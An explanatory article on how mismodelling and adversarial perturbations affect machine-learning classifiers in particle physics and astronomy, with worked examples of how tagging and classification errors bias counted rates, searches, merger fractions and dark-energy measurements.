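# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning classifiers in particle physics and astronomy

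## What scientific classifiers do and how their inputs can mislead them

A classifier is a program that takes measurements of an object and returns a score for each class the object might belong to. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its decisions stay the same when someone makes small changes to its inputs, chosen to do the most damage. Security researchers study robustness because spammers and forgers try to fool classifiers. Particle physicists and astronomers have almost no such opponents, but they train their classifiers mostly on simulated data, where the correct class of each example is known, and then apply them to real data. Any difference between the simulated data and what the instrument would really record is called *mismodelling*. A small amount of mismodelling, spread over many inputs, can change a classifier's decisions without being noticeable in routine comparisons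 of simulated and real data.

### From a collision to a sample of b-jets

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, makes bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. ATLAS, one of its detectors, can store data from only a tiny fraction of these crossings. According to *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026), custom electronics select roughly 100,000 crossings a second, and software then selects about 3,000 of those to save to disk. Each stored record is called an *event*.

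Reconstruction software then turns detector signals into objects. It builds the tracks of charged particles from hits in the silicon layers, then combines tracks and energy deposits into *jets*, narrow sprays of particles produced by a quark or gluon. Identifying what produced a jet is called *tagging*, and ATLAS needed it to observe the Higgs boson decaying to bottom quarks. A jet from a bottom quark, or b-jet, contains a hadron that lives for about 1.5 picoseconds. At LHC energies that hadron travels from a few millimetres to some centimetres before it decays, so several of the jet's tracks trace back to a point away from the collision.

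ATLAS looks for this pattern with GN2, a neural network that the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) describes in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS*. GN2 takes the properties of the jet and of up to 40 tracks. It returns the probabilities that the jet came from a bottom quark ($p_b$), a charm quark ($p_c$), a tau lepton ($p_\tau$) or something lighter ($p_u$). Physicists combine the four into one score:

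$$D_b = \ln\left(\frac{p_b}{f_c\,p_c + f_\tau\,p_\tau + (1-f_c-f_\tau)\,p_u}\right)$$

The constants $f_c$ (0.2 for GN2) and $f_\tau$ (much smaller) set the weight of each kind of background in $D_b$. A jet passes if $D_b$ exceeds a chosen *threshold*. The *signal efficiency* is the fraction of true b-jets that pass, and the *background rejection* is the fraction of other jets that fail. ATLAS instead quotes rejection as one divided by the fraction of background that passes, so a tagger that discards 99% of light jets has a light-jet rejection of 100. Lowering the threshold raises the efficiency but lets in more background. Plotting efficiency against the fraction of background that passes, for every threshold, gives a curve. The area under it, the *AUC*, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

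Physicists also moved to networks with many inputs because they can reach a higher AUC. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, trained two networks to separate the jets of Z bosons from ordinary jets. The network given four quantities designed by physicists had an AUC of 0.79, while the one given the momenta and directions of up to 64 particles in the jet, about 200 numbers, had an AUC of 0.88. ATLAS is still adding inputs. GN3, the successor to GN2, adds neutral particles and more track features, and it rejects light jets about 2.3 times better in simulated top-quark events, according to the *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026).

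All the labels in GN2's training come from simulation, including some 45 million b-jets from simulated top-quark pairs. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) lists where mismodelling can enter. The simulation approximates the collision of two proton constituents, then the shower of further quarks and gluons, their binding into hadrons, and finally the detector, whose real alignment and calibration nobody knows exactly.

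ATLAS therefore measures GN2's efficiency again in real data. Physicists select events with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets, a combination that top-quark pairs often leave behind along with two b-jets. Where the masses of both jet–lepton pairs fit a top-quark decay, about 58% of events contain two true b-jets. Events where one or both pairs fail that test form *control regions*, parts of the data with little or no signal, which ATLAS uses here to fix the share of other jets. The efficiency in data divided by the efficiency in simulation is the *scale factor*:

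$$SF = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{data}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{simulation}}}$$

The 2026 values range from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and score, and ATLAS analyses apply them as weights to simulated jets. For an earlier set of taggers, *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) reports typical corrections of less than 5% for b-jets, up to 20% for charm jets and up to 50% for light jets. CMS, another LHC experiment, uses the same ratio for single wide jets that contain both quarks of a bottom or charm pair. These jets are harder to calibrate, and *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025) describes a pure sample of them as challenging to obtain.

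Part of the scale factor's uncertainty is statistical and shrinks as data accumulate. The rest is *systematic uncertainty*, which comes from imperfect knowledge of the instrument, the simulation or the theory, and collecting more data does not by itself remove it. ATLAS estimates it by replacing one component of the simulation, such as the program that models the shower, repeating the fit and taking the change in efficiency as the uncertainty. For jets of intermediate momentum, the total uncertainty is 0.9% in the highest-scoring interval and 7.8% in the lowest.

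These numbers are good, but each scale factor averages over all jets in one interval of momentum and score. If the simulation mismodels jets with some other property, and such jets are more common in the sample being studied than in the top-quark events used for calibration, the average will be inaccurate for that sample.

### The same path for a galaxy image

*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). First Euclid statistical study of galaxy mergers* (La Marca, Wang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether collisions between galaxies feed the black holes at their centres. The team had to identify merging galaxies in images from Euclid, a European space telescope. Their software finds each galaxy, removes artefacts and faint sources, and cuts out an 80-by-80-pixel square. A neural network then turns the 6,400 brightness values into a score.

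The labels come from IllustrisTNG, a simulation of galaxy formation. A simulated galaxy counts as a merger if it merged in the previous 300 million years or will merge in the next 800 million. Astronomers cannot check whether a real galaxy will merge in that time. La Marca and colleagues blurred the simulated images as the telescope would, added noise and placed them on empty patches of real Euclid sky. They left out dust, which can alter the apparent shape of the most distant galaxies in the sample.

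The network classifies a galaxy as a merger if its score is at least 0.59, as a non-merger if its score is below 0.35, and leaves it unclassified otherwise. On simulated test images, it found 68% of the mergers (its recall, which particle physicists call signal efficiency), and 80% of the galaxies it classified as mergers were mergers (its precision). On images of the real sky, it classified 105,037 galaxies as mergers.

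It is uncertain how well such test figures predict performance on other data. The Galaxy Merger Challenge, a 2024 comparison of several methods, found recall of about 70–77% on data like the training data. Recall fell by about 20–40% on data from other sources, according to *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification* (2026).

### How the training data and the real data can differ

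Write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the class. *Distribution shift* means that the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ differs between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. *J-PAS* (2026), a work on telling stars, galaxies and quasars apart, calls this widespread in astrophysical pipelines. The joint distribution factorises in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y),$$

and the forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

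In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but an object with given measurements is as likely as before to belong to a given class. *Search for dark matter subhalos among unassociated Fermi-LAT sources* (Amerio, Malyshev and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift in a gamma-ray telescope's catalogue. Astronomers have matched about two thirds of the catalogue's sources to known objects, and bright sources far from the plane of the Milky Way are the easiest to match. A classifier trained on the matched sources is therefore applied to unmatched sources that tend to be fainter. Observing schedules that favour particular regions of the sky can also cause covariate shift, as *A self-regulated convolutional neural network for classifying variable stars* (2025) points out.

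In *prior shift*, the class proportions $p(y)$ change, while each class looks the same as before. La Marca and colleagues computed the Euclid classifier's precision on a test set that was half mergers. Its recall of 0.68 and precision of 0.80 on that set imply that it classifies about 17% of non-mergers as mergers. If only one real galaxy in ten were a merger, then out of 1,000 galaxies it would classify 68 mergers and 153 non-mergers as mergers, and its precision would fall to 31% with no change to any image. The non-merger sample would become purer for the same reason. An analyst who knows the new proportions can correct the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, multiplying each class's probability by its new share over its old one and rescaling. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes this procedure.

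A changed relation between input and class, or *concept shift*, is harder to repair because the same measurements now mean something different. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) uses a toy detector for air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. Its network estimates an energy instead of a class, but the same problem can arise. In the simulation, the signal at distance $r$ from the shower's axis is proportional to the energy times $(r/r_0)^{-3}$, with $r_0$ = 800 metres. If the true exponent were −2.8, a station at 1,600 metres would record 15% more signal than the simulation predicts for that energy, and a network relying on that station would overestimate the energy by 15%. Real simulations have faults of this sort. Physicists have long known that simulated and observed showers differ in muon content, but they don't know why.

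Kharuk studies *domain adaptation*, which trains a network to represent two datasets alike, often with labels for only one of them. This requires some idea of which shift is present, and unlabelled data may not provide it. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. Amerio and colleagues faced this difficulty with gamma-ray sources. The unmatched sources differ from the matched ones either because of how astronomers match them or because they include something new, possibly clumps of dark matter. Only an added constraint on the matching bias could distinguish the two explanations.

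### Why many tiny shifts add up

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small input change that someone computes in order to alter a classifier's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest account of why such changes exist. Take a classifier that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

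If every input shifts by the same small amount $e$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative, each shift raises the score. For $n$ inputs whose weights have average absolute value $m$, the score rises by $e\,m\,n$.

If the directions are random instead, most of the pushes cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size is the square root of the sum of the squared pushes, which is $e\,m\sqrt{n}$ for weights of equal size. Coordinated pushes therefore produce a change $\sqrt{n}$ times larger than the typical random one, although no single input moves any further. The table applies this to three input counts: the 12 quantities that *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026) uses to separate top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs, the 184 inputs of the jet tagger that Stein and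 colleagues studied, and the pixels of a Euclid cutout.

| Inputs | $n$ | Coordinated change, in units of $e\,m$ | Typical random change, in units of $e\,m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event quantities (Flek and colleagues) | 12 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Jet and track features (Stein and colleagues) | 184 | 184 | 13.6 |
| Galaxy pixels (La Marca and colleagues) | 6,400 | 6,400 | 80 |

Suppose each pixel's shift moves the score by a thousandth of the score's distance from the threshold. Random shifts would typically move the score by 8% of that distance, and coordinated shifts would move it by more than six times that distance. These figures assume a linear model with equal weights. The advantage of coordination is smaller if a few inputs carry most of the weight.

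Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear classifier that confused handwritten 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases and raised its error to 99% by shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction of the weights. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the $\sqrt{n}$ gap for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear ones whose decision boundary curves only slightly. The 2016 paper also shows that if the change must lie within $k$ randomly chosen directions out of $n$, the smallest change that flips the decision is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times larger than it would be without the restriction. Mismodelling resembles this case more than it resembles independent random changes to each input, because a single miscalibration moves many inputs together. However, its directions are not random, so the formula is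 at best a rough guide.

It is less clear whether linearity explains the behaviour of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction does. A newer proposal is based on *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions. The concepts then overlap, so a push on one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in synthetic settings that this is enough to create the vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies how a network changes internally under *adversarial training*, which here means training on perturbed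 inputs (in some kinds of domain adaptation, it means training against a second, competing network). The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open research area. This dispute matters less to someone testing a tagger. The linear model shows that small coordinated shifts can be enough to mislead a classifier, and experiments on the tagger itself can test whether that happens.

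### An attack with no attacker

A malicious attacker picks a target, studies the classifier and needs to succeed only once. A misaligned tracker instead shifts every event that passes through it, regardless of any network's weights, and degrades a measurement made from the whole sample. The shift isn't chosen to harm the classifier as much as possible, but it could still point in the most harmful direction, and the usual checks may not detect it.

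Those checks mostly compare *marginal distributions*, the distributions of each input variable alone, between simulation and data in control regions. Flek and colleagues point out that relying on them implicitly assumes that agreement in the checked variables guarantees good behaviour in the full space of inputs. This assumption can fail. Suppose two inputs are each high in half of all events, but they are always high together in the simulation and independent in the data. The histograms of both inputs match, yet a classifier that accepts events with both inputs high will accept half of the simulated events and a quarter of the real ones.

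Nobody can list every such possibility for 200 inputs, and trying random ones would miss the harmful combinations because random shifts mostly cancel. An attack searches for the harmful combinations by using the network's response to decide which way to move each input. Nachman and Shimmin imagine a demon that sits between the physical process and its observation and confuses the network as much as it can while staying hard to notice. No such demon exists, as they note, but the thought experiment gives testers a worst case to compute. A common measure of the outcome is the *fooling ratio*, the fraction of events whose predicted class changes under the perturbation.

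Nachman and Shimmin suggest that if a network withstands the attack, physicists can reasonably ignore mismodelling of that kind. This depends on the strength of the attack, and they concede that it is difficult to prove that any attack is the strongest possible. They call an attack's result a "lower bound for the upper bound", meaning that the worst possible error is at least as large as the one the attack found. The error in the real data may be far smaller, or zero.

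Finding a harmful perturbation shows how the network would respond if real data differed from the simulation in that way, but not whether they do. Flek and colleagues warn that an unconstrained attack may change the data in ways that no detector or modelling fault would produce. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) changed single pixels in simulated galaxy images to represent dead camera pixels, cosmic rays and compression errors, all of which occur in real images. But their search chose the pixel that most favoured a wrong class, whereas a cosmic ray can land anywhere in the frame. To learn how often a real survey would misclassify a galaxy in this way, an astronomer would also need to know how often such faults occur in the camera's images and what share of pixels would change the classification if affected.

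## Working out what a classification error does to a physical result

An attack on a classifier produces a changed score, a lower AUC or a fooling ratio, none of which is a physical quantity. A drop of two percentage points in signal efficiency can ruin one measurement and barely affect another, depending on how the analysis uses the selected events. It therefore makes sense, before running any tests, to work out how much error a result can tolerate.

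### A counted rate

Many measurements come down to counting. Suppose a sample contains $S$ signal events, the classifier accepts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, and it also accepts $B$ background events. The number of accepted events is

$$N = \varepsilon S + B$$

Physicists know $N$ and want $S$. They take the efficiency and the accepted background from simulation, here written $\varepsilon'$ and $B'$, and compute $\hat S = (N - B')/\varepsilon'$. Substituting the first equation gives the relative error of the answer:

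$$\frac{\hat S - S}{S} = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{\varepsilon'} + \frac{B - B'}{\varepsilon' S}$$

In an invented example, a sample contains 10,000 signal events. The analysis assumes a signal efficiency of 0.600, but the true efficiency is 0.580. The classifier also accepts 2,480 background events, as the simulation correctly predicts, so it accepts 5,800 + 2,480 = 8,280 events in total. Subtracting the background and dividing by 0.600 gives 9,667 signal events, which is 3.3% too low. The total fluctuates by about √8,280 = 91 events, which corresponds to 152 signal events, or 1.5%. The bias is about twice this statistical error, so an analyst could still mistake it for a statistical fluctuation. With ten times the data, the statistical error falls to 0.48% and the bias stays at 3.3%.

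Each 1% error in the background $B$ changes the answer by only 0.41%, because this sample contains less background than signal. If the classifier accepted 200 more background events than predicted, they would exactly replace the 200 lost signal events, and the answer would be right by accident. The same classifier would give a wrong answer in a sample with a different mix of signal and background.

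The formula also shows how much a given fooling ratio can affect the rate. If a perturbation changes the predicted class of 2% of signal events, the efficiency changes by at most two percentage points, which in this example makes the rate wrong by at most 3.3%. The change is that large only if every affected event crosses the threshold in the same direction, and it is zero if as many signal events enter the sample as leave it.

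*Core-Collapse Supernova Rates in the Dark Energy Survey* (2026) measures how often massive stars explode. Astronomers on the Dark Energy Survey (DES) repeatedly photographed the same fields with a telescope in Chile. They could obtain spectra, which reveal a supernova's type reliably, for only a minority of the explosions. They classified the others from their *light curves*, the rise and fall of brightness in several colours. After removing 145 candidates outside the survey's official footprint, they were left with 3,024 core-collapse supernovae.

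The team set the threshold so that recall roughly equals precision. When the two are equal, the sample includes as many false core-collapse supernovae as it misses real ones, so the errors cancel in the total. This balance holds only for the mix of supernovae used to set the threshold, and the team applied a further correction factor for the remaining contamination. They also checked the classifier against supernovae with spectra and found that it had mistaken 12 of 412 *Type Ia* supernovae (exploding white dwarfs) for core-collapse ones. At that rate, every 1,000 Type Ia supernovae would add about 29 to the count, or 1%. The classifier had also mistaken 3 of 15 superluminous supernovae, but with so few examples the true rate could be from about 4% to 48%.

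### A lost signal and a false exclusion

A search for a new particle first asks whether there is any signal. If only background is present, the count fluctuates by about $\sqrt{B}$, so physicists express an excess of $S$ events as $S/\sqrt{B}$ standard deviations. This approximation holds for large counts in which the signal is much smaller than the background. A classifier that accepts fractions $\varepsilon_S$ of the signal and $\varepsilon_B$ of the background multiplies the significance by

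$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}}$$

A classifier that keeps 60% of the signal and 4% of the background triples the significance. Nachman and Shimmin point out that a classifier helps a search only if it raises the significance. Losing signal lowers the significance more than adding the same proportion of background does. For example, losing 10% of the signal lowers it by 10%, while accepting 10% more background lowers it by about 5%.

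Suppose 10,000 background events pass the selection, so the count has a standard deviation of 100, and a theory predicts 1,000 signal events before selection. With an assumed efficiency of 0.60, physicists expect an excess of 600 events, or six standard deviations, which is above the five they conventionally require for a discovery. If the true efficiency is 0.45, the excess is only 4.5 standard deviations, too few to claim a discovery. This loss of one quarter is about what Nachman and Shimmin's attack caused in their low-level network.

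The same loss can make physicists reject a correct theory. Suppose they see 10,000 events and no excess. At 95% confidence, their upper limit is about 165 accepted signal events. They divide by the assumed efficiency of 0.60 and report an upper limit of 275 signal events produced. Using the true efficiency, the limit would be 367. A theory predicting 320 events would therefore be compatible with the data, but the published limit would exclude it.

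An error in the background can instead create a false signal. $S/\sqrt{B}$ accounts only for chance fluctuations, so it assumes that physicists know the expected background exactly. If the classifier accepts 2% more background than predicted, the 200 surplus events look like an excess of two standard deviations.

### A false peak in the background

Many searches look for a narrow peak in jet mass to avoid relying on a simulated background. A new particle that decays to a jet would produce jets with masses close to its own, while ordinary jets have a smoothly falling mass distribution. Physicists fit the distribution in the regions on either side of the peak, called *sidebands*, and interpolate to estimate the background under it. *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger* (2017) explains that this works if the fraction of background jets that pass the tagger depends little on jet mass.

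Taggers tend to violate this condition because mass is a good clue to a jet's origin. Even a network that receives only the particles in a jet can compute the jet's mass from them. *New jet tagging techniques at CMS* (2020) explains that, as a result, background jets that pass are more likely to have a mass near that expected for the signal. Physicists call this *background shaping* or *mass sculpting*.

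The background that passes selection at mass $m$ is $b(m)\,\varepsilon_B(m)$, where $b(m)$ is the background before selection and $\varepsilon_B(m)$ is the fraction accepted. The table gives an invented example for three mass intervals. Masses are in GeV, a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass.

| Centre of interval (GeV) | Background jets | Accepted, 1% everywhere | Accepted, 1% at 80 GeV and 0.7% elsewhere |
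|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20,000 | 200 | 140 |
| 80 | 14,000 | 140 | 140 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 70 |

The number of jets at 80 GeV can be predicted by interpolating between the outer intervals, using their geometric mean because the distribution falls roughly exponentially. With constant acceptance, this predicts 141 jets, and the sample has 140. With the uneven acceptance, it predicts 99, but the sample still has 140. The excess of 41 jets is about four times the expected fluctuation of 10, although none of them is signal.

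A tagger can produce a false peak outside the mass range it was designed for. *Jet tagging made easy* (2020) tested two taggers, one designed for masses of 60–100 GeV and the other for 170–230 GeV, and both produced a peak-like structure in the background near 100 GeV. In *Invariant Representation Driven Neural Classifier for Anti-QCD Jet Tagging* (2022), by contrast, the masses in the training data shaped the network's score, which peaked at the W boson and top quark masses.

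A tester can look for shaping by plotting the background's mass distribution before and after selection. *PAIReD jet* (2023) did this with a threshold that 1% of the background passed. The selection changed the distribution moderately, but it still fell smoothly with mass. If a peak appears, developers can retrain the tagger to depend less on mass. For one of its taggers, CMS added a second network to predict the jet mass and penalised the tagger when the prediction was accurate. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) found that several such methods reduce shaping, whereas standard methods that classify better also shape the background more.

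A tagger can shape the background even in a perfect simulation, so shaping alone is not a sign of mismodelling. Physicists who know $\varepsilon_B(m)$ exactly can correct for the shaping, but the correction fails where the true acceptance differs from the simulated one by an amount that varies with mass. A test of a tagger used in a peak search should therefore measure how a perturbation changes the background acceptance in each mass interval, because an average over all masses could hide a false peak.

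### When the class of interest is rare

Astronomers who measure what fraction of galaxies are merging have a counting problem in which the background is much larger than the signal. Let $f$ be the true fraction of mergers, $c$ the fraction of mergers that the classifier finds, and $q$ its false-positive rate, the fraction of non-mergers that it calls mergers. The apparent merger fraction is

$$f_{\text{app}} = c f + q(1-f)$$

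If 5% of galaxies are mergers and the classifier finds 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%, the apparent merger fraction is 4% (true mergers) + 4.75% (false positives) = 8.75%. More than half of the galaxies classified as mergers are not mergers. If the false-positive rate is 10%, the apparent fraction rises to 13.5%, although the true fraction is still 5%.

*The combined and respective roles of imaging and stellar kinematics* (2022) points out that when 1% of galaxies are merging, a classifier that is right about 99% of mergers and 99% of non-mergers selects as many non-mergers as mergers. In *Convolutional neural network identification of galaxy post-mergers in UNIONS using IllustrisTNG* (2021), a classifier with an AUC above 0.95 correctly identified 89% of galaxies that had recently merged. But because other galaxies outnumbered these by more than 100 to 1 in the simulation,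 only about 6% of the galaxies it selected had recently merged. The mistakes were also not random, since 46% of the false positives went on to merge within 500 million years. A study of the selected sample would therefore partly be a study of galaxies about to merge.

In *Pitfalls of AI classification of rare objects* (2023), a network applied to real images selected 10,195 of 34,264 galaxies as mergers, or 29.8%. Visual inspection confirmed 2,109 of them, or 6.2% of the whole sample. The unchecked selection suggested that the merger fraction rises rapidly with *redshift*, the stretching of light by cosmic expansion, which increases with distance. A false-positive rate that increases as galaxies become fainter and smaller in the image can create a rapid rise like this on its own, as the step from 8.75% to 13.5% illustrates. The confirmed mergers showed a trend consistent with other work.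 Nobody can inspect every candidate in the next surveys, because the same error rates applied to a billion galaxies would produce about 300 million candidates, of which 60 million would be real.

If the error rates are known, astronomers can solve the equation for the true fraction:

$$f = \frac{f_{\text{app}} - q}{c - q}$$

The answer is sensitive to $q$. An astronomer who observes a merger fraction of 13.5% and believes the false-positive rate is 5%, when it is 10%, will calculate a true fraction of 11.3% instead of 5%. *Galaxy evolution in the post-merger regime. II* (2024) derives an equivalent formula, in which the true fraction is the measured one times purity (precision) divided by completeness (recall). The purity must come from a sample with the same share of mergers as the observed galaxies. In the first example above, the purity is 46% and the formula correctly returns 5%. On a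 test set that is half mergers, the same classifier has a purity of 94%, which would give 10.3%.

Dividing by $c-q$ also magnifies errors when a classifier performs poorly. According to *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification*, a 2019 network trained on real images was 91.5% accurate on similar images, 64.6% accurate across data sets and 53.0% accurate on simulated galaxies. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, $c-q$ is twice the accuracy minus one, so these accuracies would give values of 0.83, 0.29 and 0.06. At 0.06, an error of one percentage point in the apparent fraction becomes about 17 points in the corrected fraction.

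The uncertainty in a physical result should include the uncertainty in the classification error rates. An early correction, in *The merger fraction of active and inactive galaxies in the local Universe* (2013), used a completeness of 0.8, estimated from just 12 galaxies, with an uncertainty of +0.1 and −0.2. Across that range, the corrected fraction changes by a factor of up to 1.5. *Merger or Not* (2021) treats the classification accuracies as unknowns, along with the merger fraction, and averages over their plausible values. Those values come from simulated galaxies, so the method depends on how closely the simulations resemble real galaxies, a limitation the paper notes.

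Classification errors have less effect on comparisons between two groups of galaxies. If both groups have the same error rates, $q$ cancels and the apparent difference is $c-q$ times the true difference. For the Euclid classifier, La Marca and colleagues divide the number of galaxies classified as mergers by the number classified as either mergers or non-mergers, which gives 29% for the whole sample. The network's false-positive rate of about 17% on simulated images makes that percentage hard to interpret as a true merger fraction. If the network's error rates were the same for galaxies with and without active black holes, they would shrink the difference between the two groups by about half but would not create one. The errors could create a false difference if, for example, light from an active black hole made the network more likely to classify a galaxy as a merger.

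### Supernovae and dark energy

In supernova cosmology, the classifier selects objects whose brightness is then averaged. Type Ia supernovae all have nearly the same peak luminosity once astronomers correct for the shape and colour of their light curves, so a fainter one is farther away. Comparing distance with redshift shows how fast the universe expanded at different times, which tests *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion.

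The property of dark energy that astronomers most want to know is $w$, its pressure divided by its energy density. The density of dark energy is proportional to $a^{-3(1+w)}$, where $a$ is the size of the universe. If $w=-1$, the density stays constant, and physicists call dark energy a cosmological constant. For any other value, the density changes over time.

Contaminants, mostly core-collapse supernovae, tend to be fainter than Type Ia supernovae at the same distance. If they make up a fraction $f$ of the sample and are fainter by $d$ on average, the mean brightness shifts by

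$$(1-f)\times 0 + f \times d = f d$$

Astronomers measure brightness in *magnitudes*, which are larger for fainter objects. With 3% contamination and an offset of one magnitude, the average supernova appears 0.03 magnitudes too faint. If this shift were the same at all redshifts, it would do no harm, because cosmologists fit the true luminosity of Type Ia supernovae as a free parameter, which would absorb the shift.

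A shift in supernova brightness that varies with redshift looks like a change in the universe's expansion. In a flat universe with 30% matter, raising $w$ from −1 to −0.9 makes supernovae at redshift 0.5 about 0.03 magnitudes brighter compared with nearby ones. Contamination of 3% at that redshift and none nearby would push $w$ the other way, to about −1.1. Such a difference in contamination is plausible because DES classified most of its distant supernovae from light curves but compared them with nearby supernovae that all had spectra.

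In *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, Vincenzi, Sullivan and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in simulated surveys. Their main classifier was SuperNNova, a neural network that reads a light curve as a sequence. It needs more than 100,000 training examples, but all surveys together had obtained spectra of only about 10,000 supernovae, so the team trained it on simulations. To imitate mismodelling, they simulated five versions of the survey with different assumptions about core-collapse supernovae, then tested networks trained on one version with data from another. Contamination ranged from 0.8% to 3.5% across all combinations.

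The team did not simply discard every event below a threshold. They used a method called BEAMS (Bayesian Estimation Applied to Multiple Species), which gives each supernova a likelihood with two parts:

$$L = P_{\text{Ia}}\,L_{\text{Ia}} + (1-P_{\text{Ia}})\,L_{\text{other}}$$

$P_{\text{Ia}}$ is the network's probability that the event is a Type Ia supernova, and the two $L$ terms describe how each population scatters in brightness. A doubtful event then has little influence on the distances. The table compares this method with treating every event as Type Ia, in simulations with constant $w$ and a matter density constrained by other observations.

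| Treatment | Contamination | Bias on $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| All events that pass light-curve cuts count as Type Ia | 5.7–8.0% | −0.025 to −0.082 |
| The same, after removing brightness outliers | 3.1–5.0% | about −0.01 to −0.03 |
| Main version of SuperNNova with BEAMS | 0.7–1.3% (events with $P_{\text{Ia}}$ above 0.5) | +0.002 to +0.008 |

The expected statistical error was 0.039, so contamination was a minor problem with the classifier and potentially a major one without it. The sign changes because the full method slightly overcorrects, making the supernovae seem too bright. The bias did not depend only on the amount of contamination. Without a classifier, it was largest in a simulation with 6.4% contamination, although another had 8.0%. The contaminants in the 6.4% simulation included many red type Ib supernovae, and their brightness offset varied with redshift in a way that resembled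 the effect of a different $w$.

*The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2024) analysed the real five-year sample, which included 1,635 DES supernovae. Three classifiers agreed on only 90% of them, but the resulting distances differed by at most 0.01 magnitudes, partly because most of the disputed events had little weight. Using supernovae without other cosmological data, the team estimated that contamination contributed an uncertainty of 0.028 in $w$, compared with a total of 0.152. Vincenzi and colleagues had estimated 0.004, but with a constraint on the matter density. Contamination mostly shifts $w$ and the matter density together, so an independent constraint on one limits the shift in the other. When the 2024 team replaced BEAMS with a cut at $P_{\text{Ia}} = 0.5$, $w$ moved by −0.033, about as much as it typically moved in simulations of the same change.

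Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, reanalysed the sample after recalibrating its brightness measurements. The total uncertainty from contamination fell slightly, although the part due to the choice of training simulation rose from 0.006 to 0.010. The recalibration had a much larger effect on the result. When the sample was combined with other cosmological data, the preference for dark energy that changes over time fell from 4.2 to 3.2 standard deviations. Popovic and colleagues cite an earlier critique, which noted that this preference relies on relative brightness being accurate to about 0.01 magnitudes across the whole redshift range. The largest differences between classifiers in the 2024 analysis were of that size, so a classification error that small could affect the preference if it varied with redshift in certain ways.

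Larger surveys will make the problem more pressing. Vincenzi and colleagues expected the Rubin Observatory to collect at least 25 times as many usable supernovae as DES. If the statistical error falls with the square root of the sample size, it would shrink from 0.039 to about 0.008, which is the size of the largest bias their main method produced. Spectra are expected for only a small subset of the transients that NASA's Roman telescope will find (*Calibration-Induced Systematics in SALT3 Training and Their Impact on Dark Energy Constraints*, 2026). Classifiers still make enough errors to matter. In *Photometric classification of supernovae detected by the Zwicky Transient Facility* (2026), two classifiers had Type Ia precisions of 95.8% and 98.1%. For the more precise one, most of the contaminants were Types Ib and Ic, which have light curves similar to those of Type Ia.

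New methods therefore model contamination in more detail. *Supernova Classification using the Recurrent Neural Network* (2025), a forecast for a Chinese space telescope, found that assuming a single contamination rate for the whole sample may fail to recover the correct cosmology, while adding too many free parameters greatly increases the uncertainty. *2Flow2SN* (2026) simulates both Type Ia supernovae and contaminants, applies the same survey selection to both, and infers the Type Ia fraction along with the cosmology. *Modeling the probability distribution for cosmological analysis with photometrically classified samples* (2026) instead simplifies the likelihood to make the result less sensitive to contamination. All three approaches still need a description of the contaminants.

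### Which errors real data can correct

Calibration with real data removes an efficiency error if the calibration sample resembles the sample being measured. In the counting example at the start, a scale factor of 0.580/0.600 = 0.967 would correct the efficiency and eliminate the 3.3% bias. If the scale factor had an uncertainty of 1%, it would add a 1% uncertainty to the measured rate, which collecting more signal events would not reduce.

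Because a scale factor is an average, it can leave a large error in a sample with a different mix of jets. Suppose 80% of the jets in the calibration sample are isolated, and the simulation gives their correct efficiency, 0.62. The other 20% have a close neighbour, and the simulation gives their efficiency as 0.52 when it is really 0.42. The average efficiency is then 0.600 in the simulation and 0.580 in reality, so the scale factor is again 0.967. If half the jets in the physics measurement have close neighbours, the simulation predicts an average efficiency of 0.57, which the scale factor lowers to 0.551. The true value is 0.52, so the measured rate is 5.6% too low, compared with 8.8% without calibration. Splitting the calibration by distance to the nearest jet would fix this, but physicists would first have to suspect that the distance mattered.

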